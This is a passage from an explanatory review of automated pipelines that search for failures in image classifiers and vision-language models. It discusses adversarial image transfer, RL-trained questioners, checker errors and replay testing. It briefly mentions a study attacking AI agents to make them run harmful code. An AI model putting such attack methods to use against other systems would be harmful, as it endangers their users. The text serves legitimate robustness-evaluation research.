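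Transfer rises almost steadily as the altered photographs become less similar to the originals. The exception is NCF, which transfers better than MCGAttack while changing the photograph slightly less, as we would expect if the kind of change mattered as well as its size. But NCF was also the stronger attack, fooling Swin more than three times as often. A fair comparison would match the methods on both similarity and success on the source model, and would include a perturbation attack designed to transfer.

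### Do the pictures still show what their labels say?

If a generated image has the wrong label, it will look like a failure that transfers, as ImageNet's mislabelled photographs do. All four studies took some precaution against this.

Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of Imagen's pictures and found that 3.95% did not show the requested class, including 1.45% that showed something from a different family. Because the pipeline keeps only pictures counted as classifier failures, these errors make up a larger share of its output. If a classifier fails on 5% of pictures and 1.45% show the wrong kind of object, nearly all the wrong pictures will count as failures, so they could make up 29% of what the pipeline keeps. Longer captions probably make such errors more common. Given a caption describing a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, Imagen drew the lemon without the saltshaker.

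Zhu and colleagues relied on the CLIP bonus in their score. The bonus has little weight, since going from no similarity to perfect similarity adds only as much as a ten-point rise in errors. It still seems to have helped keep the intended animal recognizable. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed that animal on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average was 8.1 with the bonus and 3.3 without it. Rating the pictures is an easier test than naming the animal without being told what it should be.

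Collins and colleagues can adjust how much of the second class enters a picture. As they raised its weight from 0 to 0.5, the mean success rate on the eight other models rose from 46.7% to 65.9%. But at high weights, some pictures contained both objects, and in others the second class had replaced the original, so a classifier that gave the "wrong" label was correct. They chose a weight of 0.2 after inspecting the pictures. They also acknowledge that visible artefacts inflated the success rate when they steered ViT-H's pictures towards random classes, the run with the highest transfer in their table.

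Song and colleagues used Gemma both to propose each edit and to judge whether the main object had survived it. They didn't count an error as a success if the instruction had named the wrong class. The search continues until a picture passes, which gives the judge repeated chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of spoiled pictures, a search that produced ten of them would get at least one accepted about 40% of the time.

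The transfer tables give a rough upper bound on the share of mislabelled images. A good classifier should be marked wrong on nearly all of them, so their share can't be much higher than the lowest failure rate among the target models.

| Generator and source model | Lowest failure rate | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen, ResNet-50 | 39% | A classifier pretrained on more data |
| Midjourney, ResNet | 86% | AlexNet |
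| Midjourney, ConvNeXt-L | 72% | EfficientNet |
| Stable Diffusion, ResNet-50, random class | 37% | ViT-H |
| Stable Diffusion, ViT-H, random class | 66% | Max-ViT |
| FLUX.2 edits, ViM | 31% | MambaVision |

The second ResNet-50 failed on 78% of Imagen's pictures, and the best of the classifiers pretrained on more data failed on 39%. At least half of the second ResNet-50's failures were therefore on pictures that a better model classified correctly, so wrong labels can't explain them. For Midjourney's pictures, the limit on wrong labels is too high to rule anything out.

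Retraining gives a second reason to trust most of Imagen's labels. Wiles and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet plus four fifths of the transformer failures, and accuracy on the remaining fifth rose from 5.6% to 88.1%. If the labels were wrong at random, the networks couldn't have learned to predict them on images they hadn't trained on. But they could have learned a consistent mistake, such as calling a lemon a saltshaker, if pictures from the same caption were in both the training and test sets.

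Neither argument deals much with ambiguous pictures. Some classifiers will label a picture of a tiger beside toilet paper as "tiger" and others will label it as "toilet paper", so the picture lowers the failure rate without fairly testing any of them.

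## Why do the failures a pipeline finds differ from one model to another?

A pipeline can produce different lists of failures for two models even if the models have the same weaknesses. The errors it happens to find guide the rest of the search, some of those errors never recur, and the program that checks the answers also makes mistakes. These effects are easiest to see in pipelines that leave photographs unaltered and search over questions.

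### A questioner trained on one model's errors

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, built such a search from three VLMs. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions about it, the model under test answers them, and a verifier judges the questions and answers. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error to earn more reward, changes only the questioner. The photographs are 1,000 images from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. For each question, the questioner earns

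$$R = \lambda_s\,(\delta_{\text{emb}} + \delta_{\text{freq}})\,V\,(1-C) \;-\; \lambda_p\,(1-V).$$

$V$ is 1 if the question is valid, meaning it is grammatical, stands alone, needs the image and has one clear answer. Otherwise $V$ is 0. $C$ is 1 if the tested model answers correctly and 0 if it errs, and the two λs set the size of the reward and the penalty. The δ terms reward novelty. $\delta_{\text{emb}}$ is 1 minus the similarity between the new question and the most similar earlier question that the model got wrong on the same photograph. $\delta_{\text{freq}}$ is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ counts the recorded questions, across all photographs, that begin with the same two words as the new one.

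For example, suppose both λs are 1 and the model answers a valid question incorrectly. The question has a similarity of 0.6 to an earlier one, and its first two words have already been recorded nine times. Its reward is 0.4 for differing from the earlier question plus 0.1 for its opening words, or 0.5. The reward would be 0 if the model answered correctly and −1 if the question were invalid.

Jain and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, and also used it as the questioner. Training raised the share of the questioner's valid questions that fooled the tested model from 32.20% to 47.58%. The best method without reinforcement learning reached 39.89%. Gemini 3 Flash, which played no part in the training, graded the answers.

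The novelty terms lower the failure rate, as the results without them show.

| Novelty terms in the reward | Failure rate | Variety of opening words | Valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.70% | 0.16 | 89.67% |
| Similarity only | 56.54% | 0.19 | 87.18% |
| Similarity and opening words | 47.58% | 0.53 | 83.44% |

Without the term for opening words, the questioner settled on a few templates that kept working, such as asking only "How many" questions. The same model therefore failed on a third or two thirds of the questions, depending on how the questioner had learned to ask, so a failure rate from such a pipeline depends as much on the questioner as on the model.

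The list of weaknesses also depends on the pipeline's settings. With one question per photograph during training, the search covered 78 skills, and with four it covered 137, although the failure rate fell from 49.41% to 42.79%. The list also depends on when training stops. The questioner relied heavily on estimating quantities early in training and moved on to anomaly detection only late, so stopping sooner would have produced a different list for the same model.

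### Comparing three models skill by skill

Jain and colleagues ran the search against two more models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and repeated everything with a larger questioner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 7B and 8B in the names give the models' sizes in billions of weights. Language models then sorted the questions by the skills they require so the researchers could compare failure rates by skill.

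| Questions | Questioner | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid questions | 3B | 47.58% | 44.55% | 29.37% |
| All valid questions | 7B | 51.33% | 54.25% | 38.97% |
| Sign recognition | 3B | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Sign recognition | 7B | 60.2% | 49.6% | 60.6% |
| Fine-grained difference detection | 3B | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Adjacency relations | 3B | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
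| Adjacency relations | 7B | 50.5% | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| Interface recognition | 3B | 56.6% | 60.9% | 23.5% |
| Interface recognition | 7B | 54.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

A skill counts as universally hard if even the best of the three models often fails at it, as with sign recognition, and as model-specific if failure rates vary widely among the models, as with spotting fine differences.

This comparison doesn't show whether any particular failure transfers. The share of valid questions and their variety differ between the tested models, so each model seems to have been tested on its own set of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B both fail on about half or more of the questions about signs, but we can't tell whether they would misread the same sign.

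The skill labels are also broad. A question from the trained questioner requires 3.3 skills on average. One published example is a question about which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model could read the stop sign correctly but get the directions wrong, and that failure could count against sign recognition.

Chance may explain much of the list of model-specific failures. Jain and colleagues include any skill with more than 20 questions, and their tables of skills don't give question counts. If every skill had 30 questions per model, random variation would typically move the gap between two models' failure rates by about 12 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B differ by 18 points overall, so among 100 such skills with no unusual differences, the widest gap would be about 49 points, which is more than the 46-point gap for fine-grained difference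 detection. Random variation would be much smaller for skills with several hundred questions.

Comparing the two questioners gives a rough check, because a real difference between models should appear with both. Jain and colleagues publish the ten most universal and the ten most model-specific skills for each questioner. The two universal lists share five skills (signs, traffic signs, logos, labels and how connectors join). The two model-specific lists share only adjacency relations, and two random picks of ten from about 100 skills would also share one on average. Adjacency is the best-supported difference between the models because it appears on both lists, with nearly identical rates under both questioners. The other model-specific skills may depend on the questioner or on chance.

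### Newer models and stronger questioners

Jain and colleagues attribute the model-specific failures to small model size and say that larger models overcome them. But Qwen3-VL-8B is also from a newer generation than the other two models. If size were the cause, most of the improvement should come in the step from 3 to 7 billion weights, which more than doubles the size, rather than the step from 7 to 8 billion, which adds only a seventh. In 16 of the 20 entries on the two model-specific lists, the failure rate falls further in the second step, and in six it doesn't fall at all in the first. Changes in training between generations are a likelier explanation for most of these improvements.

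The overall rates don't support a simple effect of model size either. Jain and colleagues report a consistent drop as the tested model grows, yet the 7B questioner fooled Qwen2.5-VL-7B more often than Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each questioner did best against the model it had started from. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a questioner might be especially good at finding its base model's errors.

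A stronger questioner can also make a model-specific weakness look general. With the 3B questioner, Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 23.5% of questions about screens and menus, far less often than the other two models. With the 7B questioner it failed on 50.0%, so Jain and colleagues list the weakness as model-specific for the first questioner and universal for the second. The 3B questioner's questions may have been too easy to expose the weakness. This example is shaky, however, because the paper reports conflicting results for this skill. It lists interface recognition among six skills that the trained questioners missed on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but its cross-model results give a failure rate of 56.6% for the same questioner and model.

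Alibaba's Qwen team made all three tested models and both questioners, so a "universal" weakness here means one that three Qwen models share. The verifier used during training was also a Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking. If it misread an image the same way as the model under test, it would mark the wrong answer as correct, and the questioner would learn to avoid questions that expose errors common to Qwen models.

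### Errors that do not recur

A vision-language model can answer the same question differently each time. A search that asks each question only once will therefore collect many errors that the model makes only occasionally, and these errors look specific to that model.

Chance alone can make two models' failures look different. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 90% chance of failing on each of 100 hard questions and a 10% chance on each of 900 others. If a tester asks each question once, the model fails on about 90 of each kind, or 180 in total. An identical copy, asked those 180 questions once, fails on about 81 of the hard ones and 9 of the others, which is half of the total. The tester would wrongly conclude that the other half were specific to the first copy. If the tester instead asks the first copy each of the 180 questions five more times and keeps those it gets wrong at least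 four times, about 83 remain, nearly all of them hard.

Most measurements of such instability come from other kinds of task. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), language models searched the same code for security flaws five times. Of the 158 flaws they found that were also on a reference list, 134 turned up in all five runs. About half of the reports that matched nothing on the list turned up only once. Some of these may be real flaws that the reference scanner missed, but the pattern fits the invented example, with solid findings recurring and doubtful ones appearing only in some runs.

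Turning the randomness down doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that about 5.5% of a text model's answers to safety prompts were failures even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. It also concluded that three or fewer runs can't establish how reliable a model is. A short calculation supports this. If a model answers a question correctly three times out of three, its true failure rate on that question could still be as high as 63%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After ten correct answers out of ten, the limit is 26%.

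### When the checker is wrong

Repetition may not remove a failure that exists only because the checker misjudged the answer, since the checker may make the same mistake every time. Jain and colleagues had people judge a sample of Gemini's decisions, with five judgements per example. People agreed with Gemini 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the model had failed. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement and say that people confirmed the gains from training.

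A checker with that error rate can still distort a comparison between models. If it misjudged a quarter of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, a true failure rate of $t$ would appear as 25% + $t$/2. The 47.58% measured on Qwen2.5-VL-3B would then correspond to a true rate of about 45%, and 71% of its recorded failures would be real. The 29.37% measured on Qwen3-VL-8B would correspond to a true rate of about 9%, and 22% of its recorded failures would be real. The assumed error rate is probably too high, because some of the disagreements must be human mistakes. But the more accurate the tested model is, the larger the share of its recorded failures that come from the checker, and these false failures will seldom match those of another model.

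Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingRL*, handled this problem by asking their checker, GPT-4o, to judge each answer five times. They accepted the majority verdict only if at least four of the five judgements agreed and the checker reported high confidence, and sent the other cases to a person. The checker's verdicts matched people's in 88.12% of the confident cases and 61.14% of the rest, so inconsistent or low-confidence judgements were a useful warning.

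People who report failures can be mistaken. In a 2021 project on questions about photographs, described below, other people rejected 14% of the reported failures. Checkers' errors can also create a false difference between models. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested AI agents with attacks that tried to make them run harmful code. For one class of attack, the success rate judged by a language model differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate at which the code actually ran.

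### Questions put unchanged to other models

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, collected questions that one model got wrong and gave them unchanged to other models. People looked at COCO photographs and tried to write questions that MoViE+MCAN, the winner of a 2020 visual question answering competition, would get wrong. Each success took about five attempts on average. Other people then confirmed the model's error and checked that the question was valid, which left 28,522 questions.

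| Model | Score on ordinary questions | Score on questions that fooled MoViE+MCAN |
|---|---|---|
| MoViE+MCAN, the model people tried to fool | 73.6 | 10.3 |
| MoViE+MCAN trained again with another random seed | 71.4 | 26.6 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.6 | 26.9 |
| VisualBERT | 70.4 | 28.7 |
| M4C, which can read text in the image | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.5 | 26.9 |
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 |

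The first model scores above zero probably because the scoring gives partial credit when some of the ten people who answered a question gave the same answer as the model. It scored about 0.1% on the questions where all ten people agreed.

Most of these failures carried over to other models. Models that score about 70 on ordinary questions scored below 30 on these. People did better on them than on ordinary questions, so the questions weren't generally unclear. Still, the retrained copy scored 16 points higher than the original model. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the question writers had partly fitted their questions to the original model's particular weights.

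The original model may score lower than the others for a simpler reason. BERT, which never sees the photograph, scores 26.9, about the same as the retrained copy, so the copy may be doing little more than guessing plausible answers. The original model would have guessed right about as often, but the questions it guessed correctly were left out of the collection. Leaving them out would pull its score well below the other models' scores even if the questions exploited nothing specific to it.

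Another flaw in this comparison is that Sheng and colleagues used part of the new collection to select the best version of every model except the original, which could have helped the others slightly.

Xu and colleagues tried to keep their questioner from specialising in one model during training. They trained it against Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose accuracy on its questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53% over four rounds. They also gave the same images and questions from each round to a fixed panel of other VLMs, and used the results to choose a version of the questioner that hadn't overfitted to Qwen. Its questions lowered the other models' accuracy too, which shows that the questions became harder in general. Because they include questions that Qwen answered correctly, the test doesn't measure whether Qwen's own failures recur in other models.

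### A developer's use of model-specific failures

For a developer, the distinction decides what to repair. Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, ran a failure-finding loop on a VLM with 460 million weights, small enough to run on a phone. A much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, served as the teacher:

1. The teacher looks at a picture and a catalogue of known weaknesses, and writes up to four questions that attack them. The loop chooses pictures more often from collections on which the small model has been failing.
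2. The small model answers.
3. The teacher grades the answers with the picture in view.
4. At the end of each round, the teacher rewrites the catalogue using the latest failures.

Over 300 rounds, the loop asked 18,148 questions and graded 17,811. The small model failed fully or partly on 78.3% of the graded questions. This is not its ordinary error rate, because the loop was designed to return to the kinds of pictures and questions the model got wrong.

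The catalogue started with 13 weaknesses that Hashmi and colleagues wrote themselves. To choose them, they compared error rates by question type on their model, the model it was built from and two rivals of similar size. A weakness shared by all four models suggested a limit of that size, while one found only in their model suggested a fault in its training data. The best candidates for repair were skills at which a rival already did well, because these were clearly learnable at that size. Like the comparison by Jain and colleagues, this one covers types of question and doesn't rerun individual failures on other models.

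The teacher added 24 more weaknesses, all within the first 51 rounds. The next 178 rounds produced no new kind of weakness. The list may have been complete, or this teacher may only have found all the errors it could recognise, a limit that Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge.

They then trained specialised versions of the model on material aimed at these weaknesses. The best one scored 72.5 on document reading, compared with 70.9 before this training and 70.3 after training on the same amount of randomly chosen material. Its scores on perception, reasoning and following instructions stayed within 0.2 points of their starting levels. Retesting the finished model on the failed questions would show more directly whether the training fixed these weaknesses.

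### A replay test

A tester can separate shared failures from model-specific ones by replaying each failure, first on the model that produced it and then on others. Suppose a questioner writes 2,000 valid questions and model A, asked each one once, answers 600 wrongly.

1. People check the 600. They discard 90 because the question was unclear or A's answer was right, which leaves 510.
2. A answers each of the 510 five more times. The tester keeps those it gets wrong at least four times, which leaves 340. The first answer doesn't count, because it is the reason the question is on the list.
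3. Three other models answer the 340 questions five times each, and the tester counts an error by the same four-in-five rule.
4. All four models also answer a random sample of the original 2,000 questions, including ones that A got right. After the same human check, this gives each model's base rate.

| Invented figures | A | B (same developer) | C (other developer) | D (other developer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
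| Base rate on the random sample | 17% | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Errors on A's 340 failures | 340, by selection | 187 (55%) | 102 (30%) | 34 (10%) |
| Points above base rate | | 43 | 15 | 0 |

A and B share many weaknesses, A and C share some, and D's errors are unrelated to A's. Without the base rates, D's 34 errors would look like a small amount of transfer. The base rates have to be measured on a sample from the same questioner, because its questions may be harder than ordinary ones for every model. If the tester has every model's answers to all 2,000 questions, a chance-corrected measure of overlap such as kappa serves the same purpose.

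Suppose that on 130 of the 340 questions, B, C and D are all correct. Those 130 are only candidates for model-specific failures. Even if A's errors were unrelated to the others', B, C and D would all be correct on about 229 of the 340, given those base rates. A is also bound to look worse than the others on questions chosen because A failed them.

A fair test uses new questions of the same kind. If 30 of the 130 questions ask for the time on a clock, the tester writes 100 new clock questions and tries them on all four models. If A gets 45 wrong and each of the others gets 10 to 15 wrong, reading clocks is a weakness specific to A. If A also gets only 15 wrong, the original 30 resulted from how the questions were selected.

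Saban's study includes the basic data for comparing models, a table of which ones passed and failed each item. At least one of four leading models failed 1,253 of the 2,664 text tasks. Saban counts 836 of these as shared failures and 417 as disagreements. In a separate set of conversations with five models from three developers, GPT-5.4 failed one group of 21 tasks 99% of the time, while the other four models never failed them. The GPT and Claude models failed another group of 10 tasks that DeepSeek's never failed, but Saban treats this pattern as a hypothesis because the group is so small. New questions of the same kind would test both patterns.

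Standard measures for automated searches are also starting to include how often a failure recurs. For text models, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this rate across independent trials, along with a false alarm rate that experts estimate from a sample.

### Old test sets after a model update

Developers often keep the failures they have found and run them again after an update. A new version would get many of them right even if it were no better than the old one. In the study by Sheng and colleagues, the retrained copy gained 16 points on the original's failures but scored two points lower on ordinary questions. To detect a real improvement, the tester needs to do new runs of both versions on the old failures and on a random sample of the questions they came from.

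An old set also can't reveal errors that the update introduced, so finding them requires a new search against the new version. Hashmi and colleagues tested their model for "doom loops", in which it repeats a phrase or line without recovering. The original model looped on 4 of 395 prompts, and on 17 after most of the additional training. Over the same training, its average score on 17 public benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3. The same picture and prompt could produce either a loop or a clean answer, so one run per prompt could easily have missed the change. A final round of training aimed at the loops reduced them to 1 in 395.

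Comparing an updated model with a rival on the old model's failures has the opposite bias and is likely to underrate the update. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 text models in turn to remove easy questions from four test sets. Models that shared a pretrained base with the filtering model fell several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) goes further and argues that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of a model's ability.

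Failures used for training are no longer a reliable test, so a developer who wants to train and test on them has to set some aside. Sheng and colleagues trained two models further on one part of their collection and tested them on another. Scores rose by only 4 to 5 points, from about 28 to 33, so the models learned some, but not most, of what the questions required.

Each update also makes an old set less reliable, because examples with wrong or debatable labels make up a growing share of the remaining failures, as they did among the ImageNet photographs that several classifiers failed on. Phang and colleagues saw this when they filtered test sets with increasingly strong models. In the two sets that recorded five people's judgements of each question, the remaining questions were increasingly ones those people had disagreed on.
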